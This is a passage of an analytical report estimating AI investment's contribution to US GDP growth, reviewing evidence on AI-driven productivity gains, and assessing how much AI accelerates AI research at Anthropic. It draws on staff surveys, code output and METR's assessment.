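Revisions to GDP data also change the shares. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives the latest growth figures as 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025 and 4% for the second. If AI's contribution is unchanged, Furman's share falls from 92% to a little over 70%.

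AI's share of GDP growth stops making sense as a measure when growth is close to zero. Axios reports that Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve estimated that AI-related investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and 0.14 points after. Growth in that quarter now stands at 0.2%, so AI's share would be 375% on the first measure and 70% on the second. The contribution in percentage points is the better figure to quote because it avoids this problem.

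### Which spending counts as AI

The national accounts have no line for AI, so analysts choose from broader categories. Knightley, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, shows what the choice does to one figure, growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026:

- All information-processing equipment, software and data centre construction made up 50% of growth.
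- A narrower measure, built on computers and software alone, made up 44%. It leaves out such things as photocopiers and medical instruments.
- The narrower measure minus net imports of computers and chips made up 36%.

Knightley considers the last of these the fairest and rounds it down to a third, because some of the computers and software have nothing to do with AI. His import correction is smaller than those above. One likely reason is that he adjusted import spending for price changes using an index of electronic component prices. Those prices have surged, so less of the rise in spending counts as extra equipment.

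Companies would also have bought plenty of software without an AI boom. Carson Group's *AI Showed Up In A Big Way In 2025 GDP Data*, from an investment firm, reports that real spending on IT equipment grew by 28% in 2025, compared with 6% a year from 2010 to 2024. Software grew by 14%, compared with 9%. It credits the two together with 0.8 points of growth, or 36% of the total, and counts all of the increase as AI-related. If only growth above the earlier pace counts, 22 of the 28 percentage points remain for equipment but just 5 of the 14 for software. Assuming that each had contributed 0.4 points:

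0.4 × 22/28 + 0.4 × 5/14 = 0.46

Before subtracting imports, the above-trend contribution is a little over half of the original 0.8. Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* treats computers this way and adds data centre construction and networking. The method is sensible, but Soto and colleagues warn that the old trend becomes a less reliable guide as years pass and other things change.

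AI investment adds to GDP growth only when spending increases, however large the total is. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment of about $600 billion in 2026, or 2% of GDP, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). If companies spend the same $600 billion in 2027, AI investment will still be about 2% of GDP but will add nothing to that year's growth.

### Chips that the accounts may miss

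Goldman Sachs and Morningstar both adjust for imports, but Goldman estimates that AI investment added about zero to GDP growth in 2025, while Morningstar estimates 0.4 percentage points. Morningstar argues that Goldman's estimate leaves out buildings, equipment other than computers, and spending on AI services that the national accounts treat as investment, such as training new models. These are all part of the AI build-out, so 0.4 is the better estimate of what official data show.

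Morningstar adds that the contribution would have been 0.6 points if the statistics had fully measured IT equipment. Carpinelli and colleagues describe one possible error. The chips and servers that cloud companies buy last for several years, so they should count as investment, but statisticians may mistake them for intermediate inputs, like the flour a bakery uses up. In the earlier example, if the imported parts were left out of investment, investment would rise by only $20 while imports still rose by $80, so measured GDP would fall by $60 instead of rising by $20.

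Some imported chips are designed in the US, which also complicates the import correction. Suppose $30 of the $80 import price pays for Nvidia's design work in California. That $30 is US output, and the accounts should record it as an export of services. If they omit it, the import correction subtracts American design work along with the foreign manufacturing.

In September 2025, Goldman Sachs's own economists estimated that AI had added $160 billion to US GDP since 2022, or about 0.3 points a year, while official data recorded only $45 billion, or 0.1 points a year (Fortune, 2025). Hatzius's "basically zero" is therefore best read as a statement about measured GDP, not as a claim that the boom produced nothing in the US.

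### The newest estimates

One of the highest recent estimates comes from Slok (2026), chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. He wrote in *The Daily Spark* in November 2026 that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to GDP growth over the last three quarters, or 65% of cumulative growth of roughly 2%. This is equivalent to about 1.7 points a year. Slok says the figure includes imports and that the net boost is "likely somewhat smaller".

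AI investment's contribution to growth is probably much smaller after subtracting imports. Chinn's August Econbrowser post, *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), found that AI investment and imports roughly cancelled out except in the second quarter, and the November post found the same for the third quarter. The Federal Reserve economists' estimate for the first quarter is higher, at 0.73 percentage points after subtracting imports. They include data centres and power facilities, which Chinn leaves out, and subtract only part of the computer imports.

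| Estimate | Period | Points added | Share of growth | Imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 1.5 | 92% | No |
| Patro and Rubinton (St. Louis Fed) | First nine months of 2025 | 1.0 | 39% | No |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | 0.4 | 15–20% | Yes |
| Carson Group | 2025 | 0.8 | 36% | No |
| Morningstar | 2025 | 0.4 | About 18% | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | About 0 | About 0 | Yes |
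| Knightley (ING) | Year to second quarter of 2026 | About 0.8 | 36% | Yes |
| Slok (Apollo) | First three quarters of 2026 | 1.3 (1.7 at a yearly rate) | 65% | No |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | About 0 | About 0 | Yes |

For 2025, the estimates that subtract imports range from zero to about 0.4 percentage points. Correcting the likely measurement errors would raise them, so the most defensible estimate is 0.4 to 0.6 points. The range for 2026 is wider and will be hard to narrow until the full year's data are in, because some imports were brought forward in the third quarter.

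### What companies would have built instead

None of these estimates shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI, as Furman himself pointed out. He suggested that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and extra growth elsewhere might have made up about half of AI's contribution. On that rough guess, his estimate of 1.5 points would fall to about 0.75, even before the import correction.

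Construction shows some signs of this. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in many places can't find construction workers. Buyers outside AI also pay more for computers and related equipment, whose prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. AI did not cause all of the decline in construction, since Knightley also blames high mortgage rates and the end of a subsidised factory boom.

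Goldman Sachs thinks AI investment displaces only a modest amount of other investment. Its economists estimate that AI companies' borrowing has raised other firms' borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points and reduced their investment by perhaps $10 billion, according to Axios. That is less than 2% of the $600 billion spent on AI, but it counts only the effect of higher borrowing costs. The same economists found that data centres also pull workers and equipment away from other projects, because builders earn more than twice the margin on data centres.

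The central bank could offset much more of the boost from AI spending. If it keeps interest rates higher because that spending is heating up the economy, other borrowers cut back, and the boom changes what the country builds more than how much it produces. Morningstar raises this possibility. In that case, even a correct figure of 0.4 or 0.6 points would be a poor measure of how much growth AI had caused.

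Rising share prices work in the other direction, because people who feel richer spend more. Econbrowser cites a study by Bigot and Espic that attributes about half of 2025's 2% growth in consumption to increased wealth. That equals about two thirds of a percentage point of GDP growth, more than Morningstar's figure for investment, although AI did not cause all of the wealth gains. Knightley estimates a much smaller effect, with wealth gains since ChatGPT's release raising consumer spending by 0.44% of GDP, or little more than 0.1 percentage points a year.

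### Building AI and using it

The investment figures measure the cost of building AI. An empty data centre adds as much to GDP in the year it is built as one running at full capacity. Productivity statistics are needed to assess whether the equipment makes other firms more productive.

Carpinelli and colleagues argue that selling AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as building the data centres. They estimate that a rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million to install and earns $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at quoted rental prices, with running costs of about $0.2 million. At those prices, the rack would pay for itself in less than a year. Their argument also assumes that a large share of the services goes to final users, but most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, many of which use AI as an intermediate input.

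GDP also doesn't subtract wear and tear. If a company replaces its servers after a few years, the replacements count as investment even though they only maintain capacity. The boom therefore adds less to the country's net income than to its GDP.

### Which figure to use

Gross spending figures such as Furman's and Apollo's are useful for judging how much of the demand for new equipment depends on AI, or how much investors have at stake. But they exaggerate how far US output would fall if the boom ended. If companies cut their AI spending by $300 billion, and 60% of that money would have gone to imports, foreign suppliers would lose $180 billion in sales and US GDP would fall by $120 billion, or about 0.4%. A fall in share prices could easily reduce GDP by more.

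AI construction's effect on US output is best measured by its contribution to GDP growth in percentage points, after subtracting imports and averaging over at least a year. Estimating whether AI has made the economy grow faster than it otherwise would have requires a model of interest rates, prices and competing projects, because the national accounts don't show what would have happened without AI.

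Separate official accounts for AI, which Korinek and McKelvey have proposed, would settle much of the remaining disagreement. Statisticians could ask cloud companies what they bought, from which country and for what purpose. Analysts would then no longer have to guess which computers are for AI, or whether the chips in them are counted as investment. Statisticians could also trace the design work included in the price of an imported server. With this information, Goldman Sachs and Morningstar would have little reason to disagree about whether AI investment contributed zero or 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth in 2025.

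## Are the small productivity effects so far a delay or a limit?

Data centres add to GDP as soon as companies build them, but AI raises productivity only when other firms use it well. Surveys and estimates of hours saved put that gain at roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year up to 2025. Some economists expect much larger gains once firms have had time to reorganise. Others think AI helps with only a limited range of work and that everything else will hold back the economy. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points a year could still prove right if the gains are only delayed, but the lowest forecasts seem more likely if AI is near a limit.

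### Had the harvest begun in 2025?

In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that productivity gains from AI had started to arrive. He estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and wrote that the US was moving from an investment phase "into a harvest phase". According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he pointed to strong output from fewer workers. Statisticians had just cut their estimate of job growth by about 403,000, and he put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%.

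Brynjolfsson warned that productivity data are noisy, and later figures soon weakened his case. Official data released on February 20 put fourth-quarter growth at 1.4%, and revisions have since lowered it to 0.2%. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated productivity growth for 2025 at about 1.9%. Wichita Liberty's *America’s Economic Engine Is Still Running* gives the official annual figure as 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024, so productivity growth slowed in the year when the gains from AI were supposed to start appearing.

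The newest data are stronger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in December 2026, reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and by 2.4% over the year. The Bureau's estimates a month earlier were 3.6% and 2.1%. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, links the change to a large upward revision of GDP. The Bureau had also raised its second-quarter figure, from the 1.4% that Newsroom America reported in August to 2.1%.

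Revising a single quarter changed growth over the whole year by 0.3 percentage points, as much as many estimates of AI's entire effect. That quarter accounts for about half of the year's growth. A few good or bad quarters therefore can't show whether the small productivity effects so far reflect a delay or a limit.

### What the utilisation correction removes

People who doubt that AI's productivity gains have started to arrive often compare two growth rates. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, labour productivity grew about 2.5%, but total factor productivity (TFP), corrected for how hard workers and machines were working, grew 0.07%. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that almost nothing is left of the boom after this correction.

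A restaurant shows why the correction is needed. In a busy summer, the same cooks and ovens serve far more meals than in a quiet winter. Output per hour jumps, although nobody has found a better way to cook. Economists call this a rise in utilisation, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco subtracts it:

adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilisation

The bank can't observe effort directly, so it infers utilisation mainly from hours per worker. When firms lengthen the working week, they usually push people and machines harder too.

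San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) has a slightly newer figure. Adjusted TFP fell by 0.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Averaging its quarterly data gives the full breakdown of labour productivity growth, in percentage points:

2.0 = 0.9 (more equipment and better skills) + 1.5 (utilisation) − 0.4 (adjusted TFP)

More than a third of the gap between labour productivity and adjusted TFP therefore comes from equipment and skills rather than utilisation. Both make workers more productive, and the equipment includes AI servers. CSIS mistakenly attributes the whole gap to people and machines working harder.

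One year is also too short a period to judge by. Adjusted TFP grew at an annual rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 and shrank at 2.19% in the second quarter of 2026. Firms don't lose know-how that quickly, so much of the swing must be noise. The August edition came out before the upward revisions and the strong third quarter.

Averages over longer periods are more reliable. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) splits up growth since the start of 2023 in the same way and compares it with earlier periods.

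| Period | Labour productivity, growth a year | Adjusted TFP, growth a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1995 | 1.5% | – | CSIS |
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% | Li |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% | Li |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% | Li |

Labour productivity has grown about one percentage point a year faster since 2023 than in the period before. Investment and utilisation explain roughly 0.6 points of that increase, and adjusted TFP explains only 0.2. That 0.2 includes the effect of all improvements in technology and methods, including AI, except whatever AI has added through investment in equipment. These figures are a much fairer summary than 0.07%, but they still don't resemble those of the late 1990s.

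### A pickup that started too early

The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. In an August 2026 review of the data for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson dates the faster trend to mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. AI investment was still small then, while Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates after the pandemic.

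In a November 2026 review for the Federal Reserve Board, Carollo and colleagues found only small effects on productivity. They also think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most of their analysis dates from June, so it doesn't cover the third-quarter jump.

These dates are good evidence about what started the pickup but weaker evidence about what has kept it going. The effects of the pandemic could have faded just as AI began to help, with no visible change in overall growth. Syverson thinks this is possible, and that AI becomes a more plausible cause as the faster growth continues.

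CSIS offers a rival explanation. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover, and later needed to hire less. Growth in hours worked slowed most from 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus staff. CSIS tested six measures of AI exposure, one of them based on about two million Claude conversations, and none predicted which industries cut back on hours or raised productivity faster.

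This is strong evidence for the years up to 2024, when the detailed industry data end. But firms can shed surplus workers only once, so this explanation should become weaker each year. If productivity keeps growing fast through 2027, there must be another cause.

CSIS also argues that a real technology boom would speed up output growth, as it did from 1995 to 2000, when output grew about 5% a year. In recent years output has grown steadily while hours have barely grown. That comparison is less convincing because the supply of workers has changed. The Economist notes that tighter immigration policy has slowed labour force growth, and Li finds that firms' demand for workers and the supply of workers have slowed together, with unemployment steady at around 4.1%. With few new workers available, even a technology boom could produce steady output growth with few extra hours.

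### How the J-curve hides gains

Brynjolfsson's talk of a harvest draws on the productivity J-curve, an idea he developed with Syverson and Daniel Rock. A firm that buys AI also has to retrain staff, redesign procedures and decide who checks the results. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, made the same point in February 2026 and added that some firms had already abandoned their AI trials. Statisticians count a new office building as output when a firm's employees build it, but when the same employees redesign the organisation, statisticians usually count only their wages.

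Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, and measured output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten have made something valuable. The next year all 100 return to ordinary work and produce 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, but the real improvement over the original 100 units is at most 15%. Part of that 15% is a return on the redesign, just as some of a factory's output is a return on its building. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

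According to Syverson, productivity could be understated for well over a decade with earlier technologies, and the total error could exceed 10%. There is also some evidence that the mechanism works with AI. *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long, 2026) describes a study by Tania Babina and colleagues in which firms that increased their AI investment gained about one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year. The study links the gains to organisational capital, meaning better procedures and ways of working. But well-run firms may both invest in AI sooner and grow faster anyway.

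The J-curve probably can't account for a large hidden gain today. Uncounted investment would have to rise by about 1% of output each year, reaching 3% in the third year, to conceal a full percentage point of growth in each of those years. If that investment were all staff time, it would take about 3% of working hours, or 72 minutes of a 40-hour week, per employee. US employees spend only 1.8 hours a week using AI for any purpose. Some firms surely invest that heavily in reorganising, but it is hard to believe the average firm does. It is more plausible that a few tenths of a point of growth are hidden.

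The national figures don't follow the predicted dip and rise either. Productivity grew faster in 2024, when most firms should still have been in the dip, than in 2025. Other causes may have hidden a dip, but if so, they could also have caused the rise that Brynjolfsson interprets as the payoff from earlier investment in AI.

### Electric motors, computers and the length of past delays

In both of the usual precedents, large productivity gains came only after a long wait. In a 2026 letter, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly dates commercial electric lighting to 1879 and the transformation of factories to the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came after each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines to suit the work.

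Computers took less time to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Labour productivity kept growing at about 1.5% a year until 1995, then grew at roughly 3% for almost a decade. That boom began about 14 years after IBM launched its personal computer. The Economist points out that retailers accounted for much of the improvement because they used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock.

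ChatGPT is four years old, a stage that electricity reached in 1883 and the personal computer in 1985. Neither had produced large productivity gains by then, so the lack of large gains from generative AI today is no reason to expect none later. Generative AI could also spread faster than either, since firms already have the computers and internet connections it needs. If large gains had really begun in 2025, they would have come much sooner than they did with electricity or the personal computer.

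The precedents also suggest how large a delayed gain might be. According to Syverson, earlier technologies of this kind raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two. That is close to Goldman Sachs's forecast for AI and far below the double-digit growth that some models project.

People choose these examples because a boom did follow, which makes them weak evidence that one always does. The same problem affects a comparison in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026). The bank used a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy had entered a period of high productivity growth by the end of 2025, and got 57% using labour productivity and 21% using adjusted TFP. When it ran the model on data that stopped in 1997, it found similarly mixed signals, although a boom was under way. This shows that a boom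 can be hard to detect while it is happening. The comparison would be better evidence about the odds of a boom today if the bank had also counted how often mixed signals appeared and no boom followed.

### Do sectors that use more AI gain more?

Comparing sectors removes some causes that affect the whole economy at once. If AI is already raising productivity, it should do so most in information, finance and professional services, which use it most, and least in mining, construction, hotels and restaurants. Syverson tested this by calculating how much each sector adds to national productivity growth:

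sector's contribution = its productivity growth × its share of hours worked

He subtracted each sector's contribution in 2007–2019 from its contribution in 2019–2025. He then compared the change with the share of the sector's firms that used AI in 2025, based on Census Bureau data weighted by employment.

Sectors that used AI more improved more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. The main exception was retail, where productivity sped up a lot despite little use of AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson acknowledges that leaving retail out is risky. Researchers can find patterns almost anywhere if they drop the one sector that doesn't fit, and retail is hardly an anomaly, given its part in the 1990s boom.

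The test has other limits. About half of the later period came before ChatGPT. The sectors that use AI most also employ many office workers, whose jobs changed a great deal when they began working from home during the pandemic. In the adoption rate, a firm that uses AI once a fortnight counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

Li ran a similar comparison using 2024 and 2025 as the later period, which suits generative AI better. Of the four sectors that use AI most (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services increased its contribution by more than other industries.

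The small productivity effects so far seem to conflict with FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), which reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. Both findings can be right, because a small sector adds little to the total. If a sector with 2% of all hours raises its productivity growth by five percentage points, national productivity growth rises by only 0.1 points. The information sector also includes software publishers, so some of its gain may come from selling AI rather than using it.

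Other tests are also inconclusive. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the agency that compiles US GDP, finds signs that AI raises productivity, but the result holds up less well under a different assumption about when AI became widespread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two uses. The sector evidence rules out a large effect before 2025, but an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points a year would be nearly impossible to separate from everything else that affected these sectors.

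### What a limit has to explain

AI's effect is small partly because people use it for so little of their work. The Economist reports that the share of US working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. Multiplying that increase by the 15% to 30% gains found in field studies gives:

1.6 × 15% to 30% = about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points

The Economist considers even this estimate too high, because it assumes that people use all the time they save productively. AI use is so low that it is enough to explain the small gains, without a J-curve or a permanent barrier.

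Weak links can't explain the small effects so far either. If AI had made that 5.7% of work free, output would be about 6% higher even if no task could replace another, but the gain so far is probably nearer 1%. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) has the best argument for an eventual limit, but its model concerns how much the remaining human tasks will slow growth once AI does far more work than it does now.

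If the small productivity effects so far reflect a limit, something would have to keep AI to roughly its present uses even as the models improve. Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that new models complete increasingly long software tasks, and people already use Claude in a wide range of occupations. A purely technical barrier therefore looks unlikely, at least for work done on a computer.

Other barriers, such as customers who prefer a human or laws that require one, would remain no matter how good the models became. But each applies only to particular kinds of work, so anyone who expects AI to stall for these reasons should be able to say which kinds.

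### What a delay has to predict

Forecasters can explain any disappointing result as a delay unless they say when they expect the gains. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI*, accepts that AI has played little part in recent productivity growth and expects that it will later. He may well be right, but he doesn't say when, so another year without gains wouldn't be evidence against his prediction.

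The economists who find small effects mostly share his expectation. Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting effects are likely, and that most of the change in the labour market is still to come. Baily, Byrne and colleagues find that generative AI resembles earlier technologies that transformed the economy, but note that such technologies have taken a long time to spread. So economists seem to disagree less about the long run than about the 2025 figures.

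Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) describes Brynjolfsson's $400 bet with the economist Robert Gordon on how fast productivity will grow this decade, which at least gives Brynjolfsson's forecast a deadline. Growth so far favours him, at 2.3% a year since late 2019 compared with 1.5% over the previous business cycle. But the bet is on total productivity growth, and much of that growth has causes that predate generative AI, so he could win even if AI contributed almost nothing.

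Records of individual firms would be a better test. If the problem is delay, a firm that reorganised around AI in 2024 should gain more in its fourth year than in its first. If its gains level off while the models keep improving, something other than time is limiting them. Statisticians could also ask firms how many hours they spend on retraining and redesign. The J-curve explanation requires a large hidden investment in this work, and a tiny number of hours would mean that investment doesn't exist.

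Comparing gains across sectors would also help distinguish a delay from a limit. If the effects are delayed, productivity growth should rise first in information, finance and professional services, and later in sectors that adopted AI more slowly, while adjusted TFP growth for the whole economy climbs towards the 2% a year of 1996–2004. If they are limited, the early sectors might still become much more productive, but their services would get cheaper and take a smaller share of spending, so TFP growth for the whole economy would hardly change.

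By 2030, ChatGPT will have been out for about as long as it took the computer boom to begin after Solow's remark. If AI is by then part of a quarter of all working hours, and productivity is still growing no faster in the sectors that use it most than in the others, delay will be a poor explanation for the small effects. If adjusted TFP growth has instead averaged 1.5% or more a year for several years, and the gains have spread well beyond the first few sectors, it will be hard to argue that AI had reached its limit in 2025.

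## How much AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies report far larger gains from using AI in their own research than appear in national productivity statistics. Their figures range from a little under 2 times to 8 times, largely because they measure different things.

### A faster task, a more productive researcher and a faster field

"Speed-up" can mean how much faster one task gets done, how much more a researcher produces, or how much faster the whole field advances. Suppose a researcher spends 60% of her time writing code and analysing data, and AI makes that part five times as fast. The other 40%, which she spends choosing experiments and interpreting the results, takes as long as before:

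time for the same work = 0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 5 = 0.52

her gain in output = 1 ÷ 0.52 = 1.9 times

Even if the coding and analysis took no time at all, her output could rise only 2.5-fold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Research speeds up less than the researcher does if experiments still have to wait for computing. A project might take ten weeks of her work and ten weeks of waiting for chips. If AI cuts the work to 5.2 weeks but doesn't shorten the wait, the project takes 15.2 weeks instead of 20, which is about 1.3 times as fast.

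She could recover some of that loss by planning her experiments better. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this:

research speed-up = (gain in researchers' output)^0.55 × (increase in computing)^0.45

If researchers produce 1.9 times as much with the same computing power, research speeds up 1.4-fold. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain in their output. These estimates rest on rough exponents, but they show how a fivefold gain on most tasks can raise the pace of progress by less than 50%.

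### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and said it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without any AI.

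Some of the jump from 1.5 to 4 probably reflects better models, but the two surveys asked different questions. The August respondents also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. That is about 16% of all their work. If this extra work were worth nothing, their 50% gain would shrink to 26%. The March question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of this extra work.

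The August respondents were not a random sample. About half answered an open invitation on company message channels, and the rest answered direct messages, which had a 31% response rate. Their answers were not anonymous, and they all worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat below four, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

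Staff surveys can also be used to argue that AI does little. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

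Under Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold gain in output would make research about 2.1 times as fast. But Anthropic's April documentation for Mythos Preview, quoted by Kwa, described the acceleration as "well short" of a doubling. Either Anthropic didn't fully trust the result of its own poll, or its research depends on computing power even more than the rule implies.

### Eight times as much code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Some of that code may replace what people would have written anyway, so output per engineer is more informative. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

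Kwa tried to work out what eight times the code implies for research. In his simplest model, researchers originally spend half their time coding, and code and other work contribute equally to the result. If the amount of other work stays the same:

gain in researchers' output = √8 = 2.8 times

The estimated speedup of AI research barely changes with the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. When the elasticity is low, extra code is worth little without more of the other work, so researchers would write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would also free a lot of their time for other work. At an elasticity of 0.5, coding would have to be about 23 times as fast and would take up only 17% of researchers' time.

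But this reasoning assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software. With that value, Kwa's model would require coding to be more than 250 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Either code is less of a bottleneck at Anthropic, or many of the extra lines add little.

There is some evidence that AI pads code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for padding with Kwa's central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold, and the gain in researchers' output to 2.1-fold. Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush suggests that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value. That would mean 2.7 times as much useful code and 1.6 times as much output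 from researchers.

Kwa's best estimate of the gain is about 2.5. By Greenblatt's rule, a gain between 1.6 and 2.5 makes research 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. Even the upper figure may overstate the engineering gain, since Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

### Tests of research tasks

Some of Anthropic's evidence resembles the task trials in other jobs. The company asks each new model to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The 52-fold gain is in the program's speed, not the speed of research, and its size depends on how inefficient the original program was.

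In another test, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of running time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

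Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive path, and had a Claude model judge whether the researcher or another Claude model had proposed the better next step. Mythos Preview's step was judged better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had already made a good choice, the models' steps were judged better only about 20% of the time. So AI can often suggest a better step when a researcher is stuck, but it cannot yet replace a good researcher's judgement. That judgement is part of the 40% in the example above.

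No published trial has randomly assigned AI to researchers inside a leading AI company. METR's developer trials are the closest, but they covered open-source programmers, and the later one did not produce a reliable figure.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the models themselves are improving. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

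The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain, but a jump combined with faster progress still fits well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

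METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI's contribution is:

1 + 0.80 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times the earlier pace

The speed-up would be somewhat larger if measured against having no AI at all, because researchers already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so most of the gain must come from people working with AI.

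The 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have been the cause. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, and the same change in training methods may be the reason. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, which shows that a change in methods can have an effect this large.

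METR thinks other causes probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Future models should help distinguish the explanations. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its progress should settle at the new rate, whereas growing help from AI should keep raising that rate.

Readers can't settle the question with METR's evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better models from the same amount of computing), key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but without the information the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the figure that matters most here.

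### Why a sevenfold change in loss is not a sevenfold speed-up

OpenAI published another measure of progress in November 2026. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct next piece)

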